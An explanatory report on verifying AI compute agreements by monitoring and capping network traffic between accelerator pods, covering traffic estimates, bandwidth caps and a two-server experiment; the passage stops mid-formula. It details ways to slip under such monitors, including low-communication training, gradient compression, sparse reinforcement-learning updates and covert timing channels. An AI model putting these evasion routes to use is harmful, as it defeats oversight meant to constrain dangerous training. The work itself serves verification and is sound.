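# Monitoring and partitioning computer networks to detect and limit unauthorised distributed AI computation

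## How AI chips are networked, and what monitoring or dividing those networks is meant to achieve

In AI governance, network monitoring and partitioning are proposed ways to check or restrict what large groups of AI chips compute by observing or limiting the data that passes between them. Training a large AI model takes thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI calculations, such as GPUs or TPUs), which work on one job for months and exchange intermediate results throughout. Anyone with access to the cables and switches that carry this data could record it, slow it down or cut it off.

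So far the field consists mostly of papers and small prototypes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warned that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies they surveyed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, prototyped a limit on how fast servers can exchange data and tested it on four accelerators.

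### Why governments might want to know about large computations

Some laws impose duties on training runs above a set size, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers). Proposed international agreements would forbid some runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes one that would let the owners of declared chips keep running existing models (inference) but bar them from large-scale training. Agreements like this need a compute threshold, which Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, define as the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. They note that the threshold can be a total in FLOP or a speed in FLOP per second. A small cluster can reach a total if it runs for long enough, while a limit on speed restricts only how much hardware works together.

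A state gains little from such an agreement if it cannot check whether its rivals comply. Baker and colleagues point out that a state which holds back alone weakens its own AI industry and still faces the hazards from everyone else's systems. They argue that testing a rival's public products is not enough, because it misses unreleased systems and because a dishonest developer might recognise the test and doctor the answers. Power meters can reveal a large cluster and support a rough estimate of its FLOP, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

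Network traffic is a more specific sign of training. During training, many copies of the model process different data, and each computes its own gradients, which are numbers for how every parameter of the model should change. The copies then combine their gradients so that they all apply the same update, a step known as gradient synchronisation. Copies that serve users have no gradients to combine, since each answers its own requests. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's method relies entirely on this difference in traffic, which is very large with today's standard training methods.

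A monitoring device on a network cable also requires no changes to the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and a scheme that relied on new security features inside the chips might have to replace many of them. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), by nacicankaya, argues for network taps, which copy the traffic on a link without interrupting it, mainly because engineers can add them to any AI data centre. Software is quicker still, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a simple monitor would take a couple of person-weeks of work. But their monitor runs on the machines of the party it is supposed to check, and they call it trivially spoofable. Baker and colleagues expect the strongest taps to need redesigned hardware next to the chip, though not a redesigned chip.

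### From one accelerator to the public internet

Inside a server, a general-purpose connection called PCI Express joins the accelerators to the processors, storage and network cards. It is too slow for the heaviest exchanges, so NVIDIA, the largest maker of accelerators, adds its own link, called NVLink. In NVIDIA's current rack-scale machines, NVLink joins all 72 accelerators in a rack over copper, and NVIDIA says the rack behaves like one large accelerator to software. A group of accelerators joined by fast links like these is called a pod. When engineers split the arithmetic of a single layer of a model across several chips, the chips have to exchange results several times per layer. According to the tutorial *The Life of a Token* (2026), engineers therefore usually keep this traffic inside one server or a similarly fast group.

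Copper works over only about three to five metres at these speeds, so links between racks are usually optical fibre. They run either Ethernet or InfiniBand, a dedicated high-performance network. Copies of a model typically synchronise gradients over these links once per update. Under the right conditions, a passive splitter can divert part of the light from a fibre for monitoring. Copying a signal from copper takes either extra electronics in its path or a modified switch, and nacicankaya concludes that both require a manufacturer's help. Standard tools can often capture and read training traffic on Ethernet, according to *The Life of a Token*, but NVLink is proprietary, and inspecting it directly takes specialised hardware.

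NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* lists three networks besides the one that connects the accelerators. A storage network carries training data in and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) out. An "in-band" management network carries logins, job schedules and user requests, and an "out-of-band" management network lets staff configure the machines.

A small number of fibres leave the building at the edge of the data centre. Data that cross this boundary are edge traffic, which engineers call north-south traffic. Data that pass between machines inside are internal traffic, or east-west. Sources differ on how to classify storage traffic. The storage network is east-west according to nacicankaya, but NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* puts storage on the north-south network and names it as that network's main user. A rule that ordered operators to monitor "north-south traffic" could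 therefore cover storage at one site and miss it at another. If traffic is classified by physical location, data that travel to a storage rack in the same building are internal traffic.

Some owners join their data centres with private fibre. NVIDIA sells equipment for this called Spectrum-XGS, which adjusts its congestion control to the distance between sites so that they can work as one system. Everyone else uses the public internet, where their data share lines with other people's traffic and cross networks that neither the sender nor the receiver controls.

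Engineers quote network speeds in bits per second (small b) and chip-to-chip speeds in bytes per second (capital B). One byte is eight bits, so 1.6 Tb/s equals 0.2 TB/s. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* mistakenly lists a network card's speed as 1.6 TB/s, eight times NVIDIA's figure of 1.6 Tb/s. NVIDIA also adds both directions together when it quotes NVLink speeds, whereas a network card's rated speed applies to each direction.

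The table gives a current figure for each stretch of the network. The rack and storage figures are for Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 generation of hardware. The management figure comes from NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*. The edge figure is nacicankaya's estimate of what a large site needs to serve text to users. The last two rows are ordinary commercial speeds.

| Stretch | Usual medium | Typical speed | The same in GB/s, one way |
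|---|---|---|---|
| Between accelerators in one rack (NVLink 6) | Copper | 3.6 TB/s per accelerator, both directions added | 1,800 |
| Between racks | Optical fibre | 1.6 Tb/s per accelerator | 200 |
| Storage network | Optical fibre | Up to 800 Gb/s per network processor | 100 |
| Out-of-band management | Copper | 1 Gb/s per port | 0.125 |
| Data-centre edge | Optical fibre | About 600 Gb/s for 200,000 accelerators | 75 for the whole site |
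| Private fibre between sites | Optical fibre | 400 to 800 Gb/s per wavelength of light, with dozens of wavelengths on a fibre pair | 50 to 100 per wavelength |
| Public internet, business connection | Mixed | 1 to 10 Gb/s | 0.125 to 1.25 |

An accelerator's bandwidth is nine times lower to other racks than within its own. The ratio was the same in the previous generation, at half the speeds. Divided evenly, the estimated bandwidth at the edge comes to 3 Mb/s per accelerator, about 500,000 times less than a Rubin accelerator has to other racks. But that estimate is of the bandwidth needed, based on older H100 servers, and an owner could physically lay more fibre. A scheme that relies on limited bandwidth at the edge therefore has to include counting the fibres.

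Even the slowest link in the table, a single management port, carries 125 times the 1 MB/s limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose between servers. Their prototype did not monitor the management network, but they say a complete monitor would have to.

### Measuring, limiting and dividing

Monitoring a network produces evidence about a computation without disturbing it. The easiest evidence to obtain is data on how accelerators are linked and how much bandwidth they use, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that cloud companies already collect for commercial reasons. A network tap also captures the content of the traffic. To protect secrets, it can pass on only a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture all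 of a cluster's incoming and outgoing traffic for later checks. These methods do not stop a forbidden computation, but they make it discoverable if someone compares the records with what the owner claimed.

A bandwidth cap, an enforced upper limit on the data rate between pods or sites, is meant to make large-scale training impractically slow while allowing inference to continue. It works without inspecting the content of the traffic. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, five of which include restrictions on bandwidth or latency (the delay on a link). However, a cap gives almost no information about the work being done under it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that it cannot distinguish inference on one model from inference on another, and that it does not limit training small enough to fit within a single pod or site.

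Segmentation divides a network into parts that cannot exchange data, or can do so only through a controlled point. Data centres routinely segment their networks for their own reasons. In NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, for example, the in-band and out-of-band management networks are segments of one physical Ethernet network. A division that exists only in switch settings is weak against someone who controls the switches, so nacicankaya prefers separate wiring, because a wire's position gives firmer assurance than the labels on data packets. In the most extreme form of segmentation, the owner disconnects the accelerators entirely or powers them off, and inspectors from rival states confirm it. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort, because the owner loses inference income as well as the ability to train.

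What a monitoring device can detect depends on where it sits. Inside the data centre it is closest to the computation, but it registers only the traffic that reaches its level of the network. Some of Google's pods hold more than 9,000 accelerators, and nacicankaya points out that an entire frontier training run could finish inside one without crossing a tap between pods. Every instruction to the machines and every result has to pass through the data centre's edge, so perfect capture there would in principle make all other taps unnecessary. Perfect capture is difficult, however, because an operator could still use a covert channel, a path that carries information outside the traffic a monitor can account for, such as the precise timing of packets.

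Links between sites matter when one training run spans several facilities that each look modest. Baker and colleagues count chips under a single controller as one cluster even if they are in many locations, so by their definition, spreading the hardware out does not take it below the threshold. But the traffic that would reveal the training run then travels between buildings, and inspectors inside any one building would see only that building's share.

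### Declared facilities and undeclared computations

The operator is the party that runs the monitored hardware. Verification papers usually call it the "prover". It may be a company or, under an international agreement, a government that answers for the companies on its territory. The verifier, which checks whether the operator follows the rules, may be a government body or a third party.

In the first of two situations, the operator has declared its facility and lets the verifier install equipment there, but may cheat if it expects not to be caught. Most of the engineering proposals assume this case. The equipment can measure and limit traffic or divide the network, but there is disagreement about whether both sides can trust it. The verifier wants to be sure that no traffic bypasses the equipment, and the operator wants to be sure that it does not leak model weights or customers' data.

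*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that checks on declared chips cannot rule out training in a secret data centre. Verifiers must find such a site before they can attach monitoring devices to it. According to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has located facilities that house 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, but it looked only for large ones, and a determined search would find more. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (computing power measured in NVIDIA H100 accelerators), but may miss smaller ones. If the computing needed for a violation keeps shrinking, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to stop working before the monitoring of known ones does.

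A hidden computation could run on rented cloud machines, with the customer concealing it from an operator who may be willing to help detect it. The cloud company's own records are then the natural place to start. The computation could also be spread across many small sites, and the traffic between them might be one of the few signs of it.

Baker and colleagues reason that a violator will choose the route least likely to be detected, so excellent monitoring of declared data centres adds little if hidden ones are easy to run. They add that a violator could also split unaccounted-for computing between declared and hidden sites.

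## How much traffic training and inference send

A large model does not fit on one accelerator. *The Life of a Token* gives the example of a 100-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 200 GB at two bytes per parameter, and notes that training often needs four to ten times as much memory as the model alone. A single accelerator would also take years to process the training data. Engineers therefore divide the work, and what travels over the network depends on how they divide it.

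### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, several full copies of the model train on different parts of the data. Without gradient synchronisation, the copies would drift apart and each would learn from only a fraction of the data. They usually synchronise through an operation called AllReduce, which adds up the gradients from all the copies and gives each copy the total. There is one gradient per parameter, so the total size of the gradients is the number of parameters times the bytes per gradient. For a small model with 128 million parameters and two bytes per gradient, this is 256 MB. In the widely used "ring" version of AllReduce, each of *p* copies sends 2(*p* − 1)/*p* times the size of the gradients, which is nearly double when there are many copies.

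Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator a run of consecutive layers. Each accelerator sends its activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) to the accelerator with the following layers, and gradients of the same size come back later. The size of each transfer is the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) being processed, times the number of values per token, times the bytes per value. In the tutorial's example of 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with 768 values per token, about 50 MB passes in each direction between one accelerator and the next.

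Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside every layer, which typically requires four AllReduce operations per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In the same example, each operation involves 50 MB, and one occurs every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many "expert" blocks and each token goes to only a few of them. The experts are on different accelerators, so each token's activations travel to the chosen experts and the results travel back.

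A model that answers users performs only the forward pass. According to *RAPID-LLM* (2025), inference largely reuses the communication patterns of that pass, so a model spread over many accelerators still produces tensor, pipeline and expert traffic when it serves users. The big difference from training is that copies of the model have no gradients to synchronise with each other. A monitor inside one copy would register heavy traffic during both training and inference.

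The share of training traffic that leaves the server depends on the model, the batch size and the layout, so published figures can differ widely without conflicting. *UB-Mesh* (2025), which proposes a data-centre network design, attributes about 97% of traffic to tensor parallelism and the related practice of splitting long sequences across accelerators, both of which engineers try to keep local. *NIXT* (Jia, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a production cluster, where training a 340-billion-parameter model on 2,048 H100s sent 70.4% of the bytes over the network between servers and 29.6% over NVLink. That breakdown covers only a sample of group operations such as AllReduce, and it leaves out the direct transfers of pipeline parallelism.

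Their measurements also show that training traffic is repetitive. A handful of combinations of group and message size made up most of the operations, and the main traffic between servers consisted of messages of 13 to 27 MB among groups of 32 accelerators, each on a different server. *The Life of a Token* describes the pattern as bursts lasting milliseconds, close to the full speed of the link, separated by quieter periods of calculation. A monitor that samples fast enough can therefore look for this rhythm as well as for a large volume of traffic.

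### The gap for a 671-billion-parameter model

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per gradient, one exchange involves 1.34 TB. They assume a training step takes on the order of 10 seconds, which gives 134 GB/s in each direction. They add the two directions and round to 10¹¹ bytes per second.

If each accelerator in a 72-accelerator inference pod processes 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token, the pod has to send and receive about 1.4 MB/s. Training needs roughly 93,000 times as much traffic in each direction.

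These inputs are all approximate. The calculation assumes that the pod holds one whole copy of the model, but a copy in training needs more memory and may fill several pods, and each pod would then exchange only its share of the gradients. It also assumes that each copy sends its gradients once and receives the total once, as with a central server. Passing them around a ring instead would nearly double the traffic. The inference speed is near the top of what current hardware achieves. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

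| Assumption | Training, each way | Inference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 134 GB/s | 1.4 MB/s | 93,000 |
| Ring exchange among many copies | 268 GB/s | 1.4 MB/s | 186,000 |
| Step of 60 seconds | 22 GB/s | 1.4 MB/s | 16,000 |
| Training copy spread over four pods | 34 GB/s | 1.4 MB/s | 23,000 |
| 1,000 tokens per second per accelerator | 134 GB/s | 0.14 MB/s | 930,000 |
| Exchanges 100 times rarer and 100 times smaller | 13 MB/s | 1.4 MB/s | 9 |

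The last row comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Scher and Thiergart think an operator could probably combine two savings: letting copies train alone for 100 steps between exchanges, as in DiLoCo, and compressing the gradients about 100-fold. They call multiplying the two savings imprecise, partly because the evidence for such strong compression comes from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Their example is Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters on pods of 128 H100s. Without the savings, the gradients take 131 GB/s and the tokens 85 KB/s, a ratio of about 1.5 million. With both savings, the ratio is still about 150.

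Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from inference speed. Scher and Thiergart use a published figure that works out to about 300 tokens per second per accelerator, about a thirtieth of the speed Sarbakysh and Moskvin use. Faster inference produces more legitimate traffic in which a violator could hide. Operators could reduce this traffic by compressing text. Scher and Thiergart suggest, but do not demonstrate, that text can be compressed to less than one bit per token.

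The gap is also smaller if a violator splits the model between pods by layer, because activations then cross the boundary instead of gradients. Between layers, Llama 3.1 represents each token as 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each, which is about 15,000 times as much data in each direction as the 17 bits needed for the token itself. Scher and Thiergart give a more cautious estimate of 1,000 times or more, and they warn that sparser model designs might allow much smaller transfers.

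### Inference that sends a lot of data

The calculation above counts only the text that enters and leaves a pod. Large services now often handle a request in two phases on different machines. One machine reads the prompt (prefill) and builds a cache of intermediate results, called the KV cache. It then sends the cache to another machine, which writes the answer (decode).

The cache is far bigger than the text. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that a 4,000-token request produces a cache of 0.12 to 0.27 GB, depending on which of three recent models is used. The tokens themselves would take about 8 KB.

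*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, benchmarked how fast groups of eight H200 accelerators produce the key-value cache during prefill. With MiniMax-M2.5, a model of 229 billion parameters, one group produced about 60 Gb/s on prompts of 32,000 tokens. At that rate, 72 accelerators would produce 67 GB/s. Gradient synchronisation for the same model would require 46 GB/s with a 10-second training step. If prefill and decode are on opposite sides of the monitored boundary, inference can therefore send as much traffic across it as training.

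Newer designs shrink the cache. Ring-2.5-1T, a model with a trillion parameters, produced only 2.6 Gb/s per group on prompts of the same length, or 2.9 GB/s for 72 accelerators. Sending its gradients would take about 70 times as much bandwidth. That margin is usable but much smaller than the factor of 93,000, and low-communication training could eliminate it.

An operator can avoid the problem by running a request's prefill and decode phases in the same pod, but this gives up some flexibility. The industry may be moving the other way. *Prefill-as-a-Service* argues for putting prefill in a separate data centre, and models a case in which 32 accelerators send an average of 13 Gb/s to another cluster. The direction of the traffic could still help a verifier distinguish inference from training, because the cache flows from prefill machines to decode machines, while gradient synchronisation sends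 similar amounts both ways.

Images are a smaller complication. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two-node experiment, image generation peaked at about 700 KB/s with one request every two seconds, and video generation sent less because each clip took longer to compute. A busy pod would handle requests much more often. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting many pods to text and overseeing the rest more closely.

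Every inference pod also has to load its model, which for DeepSeek-R1 means receiving 1.34 TB. Loading is rare and sends data in only one direction, so a verifier could allow for it. One option Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose is to pass the weights through a server the verifier trusts, which would check them before they enter the cluster.

### Training that sends little

An exception for loading models becomes risky with reinforcement learning, a standard later stage of training. The model generates many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the computation. The trainer then sends the new weights to the machines that generate the next attempts. If those machines are in an inference pod, the traffic into the pod looks like repeated model loading.

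As developers run it today, this stage sends a lot of traffic. The trainer in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) sends about 260 GB of weights to six inference engines after every step. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports moving the weights of a trillion-parameter model from 256 training accelerators to 128 inference accelerators in 1.3 seconds. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a trainer and inference machines that are in separate pools but joined by a high-bandwidth network.

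But the trainer can send updated weights in a much smaller form. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the weights, as stored on the inference machines, do not change from one step to the next. Those machines use a 16-bit number format that rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight, and the changes in each reinforcement learning step are usually smaller than that. The trainer keeps a more precise copy, in which the small changes add up, and sends only the values that differ after rounding. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut an update from 14 GB to 140 MB without altering the result. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) claims a similar hundredfold reduction.

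Miahi and Belilovsky measured this on models of up to 7 billion parameters. If the result also held at 671 billion, an update would take about 13 GB. Sending one every ten minutes would average 22 MB/s, about 15 times the pod's ordinary text traffic but 6,000 times less than conventional gradient synchronisation. If the trainer fits inside one pod, its gradients may never cross a monitored boundary. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that limits on traffic between machines may not be effective against reinforcement learning, and leave the analysis to later work. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar worry about synthetic data, because generating training text is inference and could account for most of the computation behind a new model.

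Fine-tuning can also update only a small share of the weights, as in a method called LoRA. The copies then exchange gradients only for that share. If it were 0.1% of DeepSeek-R1's weights, synchronisation would need 134 MB/s, about 93 times the inference traffic. At 0.01%, the ratio would fall to 9. These ratios are calculated; Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test LoRA. They list it among the methods that might close the gap between training and inference traffic, including its possible use for training a model from scratch.

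Scientific computing raises the opposite problem, since a job unrelated to AI might look like training. A weather simulation spread over many servers must exchange results between neighbouring regions throughout the run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test such work either, so it is unclear how often a monitor that measures only traffic volume would raise a false alarm. A monitor could also use chip telemetry, such as power draw and temperature. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used it to tell training from inference and non-AI work with 98.2% accuracy.

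## Capping bandwidth between groups of chips

A bandwidth cap relies on the fact that training sends more data between groups of chips than inference does. The main difficulty is choosing the limit, because a cap high enough for busy inference may also allow low-communication training.

### From fixed sets to a switch on the cable

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed the "fixed set", a small group of chips with fast links to each other that the owner cannot easily connect to chips outside the group. The manufacturer would build in the restriction, which suits export controls. The US policy memo *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets and restricted bandwidth among the conditions that could keep exported chips from being used for unauthorised training. According to the memo, some of the mechanisms on its list may need years of research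 before they are secure.

A restriction built in at the factory does not affect the millions of accelerators already in use. Scher and Thiergart therefore proposed moving it from the chip to the networking equipment. The owner arranges accelerators in pods of about 128, with ordinary fast links inside each pod. Each pod connects to everything else through a device with a physical switch, which sets the bandwidth to either about 1 Mb/s or a normal data-centre speed such as 400 Gb/s. Inspectors check the switch's position on random visits, and cameras monitor it between visits. The inspectors need access to the building, but not to the operator's code, weights or data.

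The figure of 128 comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta used 128 H100s per copy of the model for most of its initial training. Scher and Thiergart think a similar number suits efficient inference, although about ten chips were enough to hold some of the best models at the time. They also mention much smaller pods, of perhaps four chips, for an agreement that restricts inference on very large models. Llama 3.1 405B at 16-bit precision, for example, needs more than eight H100s.

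The cap works only if the pod has no other way to communicate. Verifiers would have to inspect the wiring and monitor the supply chain of the approved cables and switches. Scher and Thiergart also suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, because even a hidden transmitter only as fast as a 5G phone could send far more data than the cap allows.

Unlike a fixed set, a cap in the network is easy to reverse. Scher and Thiergart count this as an advantage, because the parties can adjust the cap as training methods change, or lift it if large training runs become safe. But a government that left the agreement could regain its full training capacity almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart rate the scheme's feasibility as high and estimate that it needs less than two years of development. Until it is ready, staff could unplug cables instead.

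### How low the cap has to be

Scher and Thiergart derive the cap from their estimates of inference and training traffic for Llama 3.1 405B. The inference estimate of 85 KB/s assumes a pod that almost only processes prompts, since generating answers sends out only about 17 KB/s. A violator using 100-fold compression and 100 steps between exchanges would send 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s in each direction. They want such training to take about 100 times longer than it would with fast links, so they set the cap at 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) in each direction, which is still slightly above what inference needs.

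Reducing communication shortens a training run much more behind a bandwidth cap than in an ordinary data centre. If exchanging data takes up 10% of the time in a normal run, eliminating it shortens the run by only about 10%. Behind a cap, exchanges take up more than 99% of the time, so a method that halves the data nearly halves the length of the run.

Scher and Thiergart also consider a violator who splits one very deep model by layer across 128 pods and sends activations between them. They assume a narrow model, with 5,000 16-bit values per token, or 10 KB. At 125 KB/s, only 12.5 tokens per second get through. Even if compression and other tricks raised this to 1,250 tokens per second, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama.

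They describe the cap as an illustration rather than a recommendation, and it already looks too low for current inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a pod of 72 newer accelerators needs 1.4 MB/s, about 11 times the 1 Mb/s cap. Compressing the text to one bit per token would reduce this to 90 KB/s, which is under the cap. The alternative is to raise the cap, but setting it just above 1.4 MB/s would slow the violator's most economical training of DeepSeek-R1 only about ninefold. The aim of a hundredfold slowdown therefore depends on compression that nobody has yet demonstrated in this setting.

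The cap's effect also depends on the limits of low-communication training. At 1 Mb/s, sending 8.12 GB takes 18 hours, during which a pod could complete about 10,000 more training steps by itself. Scher and Thiergart count most of that time as lost, because copies of the model diverge if they train alone for too long. The results they cite go up to 500 steps between exchanges, and only on small models. If a later method allowed thousands of steps between exchanges without harming the model, the same cap would slow a violator much less.

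### Loading a model through a capped link

The table shows how long it takes to move DeepSeek-R1's 1.34 TB at four speeds, and how many times slower training would become. It assumes 10-second training steps, a pod that holds a whole copy of the model, and accelerators that keep calculating during transfers. "None" means each exchange finishes before the next one has to start.

| Limit per pod | Time to move 1.34 TB | Slowdown with an exchange every step | Slowdown with an exchange every 100 steps | Slowdown with 100-fold compression as well |
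|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 27 seconds | 2.7 times | None | None |
| 1 Gb/s | 3 hours | 1,070 times | 11 times | None |
| 1 MB/s | 15.5 days | 134,000 times | 1,340 times | 13 times |
| 1 Mb/s | 124 days | 1,070,000 times | 10,700 times | 107 times |

Against standard training, any limit from 1 Gb/s downwards is crippling. Against the most economical methods, only 1 Mb/s reaches Scher and Thiergart's target.

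The second column also shows why a cap needs an exception. An operator could not run an inference business if loading a model took 124 days, and even 15.5 days is longer than many companies would accept for an update. Scher and Thiergart propose letting each pod use the switch's fast position about once every 48 hours. At that speed, DeepSeek-R1 would load in 27 seconds.

But 27 seconds is also long enough for a full exchange of gradients, so every fast window allows one synchronisation. One exchange every 48 hours is one per 17,000 steps, about 35 times less often than in the runs Scher and Thiergart cite, which synchronise every 500 steps. The window is therefore probably a small risk today if it stays short and rare. A switch that opened only for incoming data would reduce the risk further, because gradient synchronisation needs data to flow in both directions. A company that wanted to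 move a pod to a different model might still have to wait two days for the next window.

### The two-node experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin published the first test with real AI workloads in July 2026. They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 accelerators, the generation before the H100. An ordinary 100 Gb/s Ethernet link joined the servers. Inside each server, the accelerators communicated over PCI Express at about 32 GB/s, roughly a twentieth of NVLink's speed on the same generation of chips.

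A small monitoring program on each of the two servers kept running totals of the bytes and packets sent to and received from the other. It separately measured PCI Express traffic inside the server. A database collected the counts every 15 seconds, which was too infrequent to record individual bursts because training exchanges last only milliseconds. Most of the graphs show five-minute averages of about 20 samples each, so rapid bursts appear as a steady flow.

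The violating runs trained Llama 3.1 8B and a 3.7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model across all four accelerators. Both runs used a method that stores only part of the weights on each accelerator, so the servers had to exchange weights as well as gradients at every step. The compliant runs served text, images and video. A later run trained Llama 3.1 8B again with DiLoCo, and each server trained alone for 500 steps between exchanges.

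| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Standard training, both models | 2 to 3 GB/s, continuous |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo | Almost none, with spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Text inference (Llama 2 70B) | About 10 KB/s on average |
| Image generation (Stable Diffusion XL) | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation (Wan2.2) | Below image generation |

From these results, they chose to trigger an alert when traffic exceeded 1 MB/s or totalled more than 2 GB in one hour. Standard training reached at least 2,000 times the 1 MB/s threshold. DiLoCo cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its spikes were still 150 to 200 times that threshold, and the monitor flagged the run.

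The hourly total is probably the more reliable of the two rules. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that a monitor with 15-second samples can miss short bursts, and that alerts on momentary rates are noisy, but a burst still adds to the hourly total. One uncompressed exchange for an 8-billion-parameter model is about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, eight times the hourly allowance. However, loading a model also breaks both rules, so it would need an exception here too.

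The DiLoCo result is weaker evidence for an enforced cap than for an alert. The exchanges ran over an unrestricted link and stood out because they were fast. An operator could spread the same data over a longer time, so a cap's usefulness depends on how much it slows the run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin state that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would keep a violating run from finishing in a reasonable time, but their totals suggest a more modest effect on this run. Sending 10 TB at 2 GB/s takes about an hour and a half, and sending 100 GB at 1 MB/s takes about 28 hours, so the cap would have made training roughly 20 times slower. They used a basic version of DiLoCo and say they do not know whether a dangerous training run could manage with much less traffic.

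The margin for images is also thin. The test sent only one request every two seconds. If traffic rises in proportion to requests, three requests every four seconds would exceed 1 MB/s. The hourly rule is stricter, since 2 GB per hour is an average of 556 KB/s. A service that sustained 700 KB/s would trigger the alert after 48 minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin sensibly recommend fitting the limits to each cluster's workload, but this gives the operator a reason to claim that its workload needs a high limit.

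A verifier also cannot apply the 1 MB/s threshold directly to a production pod. It came from servers with two accelerators each, and it is lower than the 1.4 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate for text inference on 72 accelerators. All their models fitted on one or two accelerators, while companies often spread one model over dozens. They also left out research experiments, which account for a significant share of AI computing, and common inference techniques such as KV caching. Measurements from a busy commercial cluster would be more informative than another small experiment.

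Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a protocol in which the verifier supplies the monitoring program and the operator installs it. The operator must then vouch that the program covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered its readings. In the simplest version, the verifier takes the operator's word. In a stronger version, a security chip in the server signs evidence that the right software is running. The prototype had no such protection. They consider it suitable for building confidence within one country, where a company might adopt it voluntarily, but not for checking a hostile state.

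### Limiting traffic in separate hardware

A limiter in separate hardware would be harder to falsify than a program on the operator's server. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering firm Amodo Design prototyped one in 2026. The prototype caps the bandwidth of each tray (a single server in a rack) with data processing units (DPUs). Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes these as programmable network processors that sit between a server's network card and its main processor. A DPU has its own memory and processor cores, so it can hold back packets whatever software the server is running. The verifier would still need assurance that the operator had not reprogrammed the DPU.

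Many AI servers already contain a DPU, but it is often on the wrong network for this purpose. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* lists four adapters for the network between accelerators and one DPU in each tray of the current GB300 machines. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* assigns the DPU to storage and in-band management. A limiter that ran only on that DPU would not limit traffic on the network that normally carries gradients, so the operator would have to disconnect that network or add DPUs to it. NVLink also bypasses the DPU, so the pod in a rack-scale machine would in practice be the whole rack, even if each tray had its own limit.

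Limiting traffic takes much less work than recording it. When Amodo Design tried to hash all the traffic on a 400 Gb/s DPU, the fastest method reached only about 162 Gb/s, because the data had to pass through the card's memory twice. The firm concluded that this DPU was not viable for hashing traffic at full speed. Capping a link also makes it much easier to record. At 1 Gb/s, the same card would have ample capacity to hash all the traffic, so the verifier could use one device to both cap and record the link, except during the fast windows for loading models.

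### A higher cap around smaller pods

Limiting the size of each pod can also restrict training. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the verification technology company Lucid Computing, proposes a generous bandwidth cap and pods with little spare memory. Each pod is a rack of 72 accelerators with a cap of 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over 60 seconds. Lucid Computing estimates that text needs at most 5 to 6 MB/s and that an image-heavy workload needs 30 to 60 MB/s, so the cap should hardly affect operators who follow the rules. The cap is equivalent to about 1.7 MB/s per accelerator, compared with 0.5 MB/s in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's servers and only 1 KB/s in Scher and Thiergart's pods.

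The design is meant to prevent anyone from training models much larger than today's. Lucid Computing assumes that the largest current models have about 6 trillion parameters and that one rack has enough memory to run one. Training a model ten times larger would take at least 480 TB of memory for the weights and other training data. A rack has 30.5 TB of memory, of which 13.5 TB is fast, so a violator would have to spread each copy of the model over at least 16 racks. DiLoCo would then help very little, because it reduces traffic between copies of a model, and here the parts of a single copy would have to communicate over the capped links.

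The brief adds a router that sends every incoming request to a random rack. A violator who wanted to pass activations to the rack with the next layers could not choose where they went. The estimated slowdown is

T × 2(*S* − 1) × *b* / (*f* × *β*)

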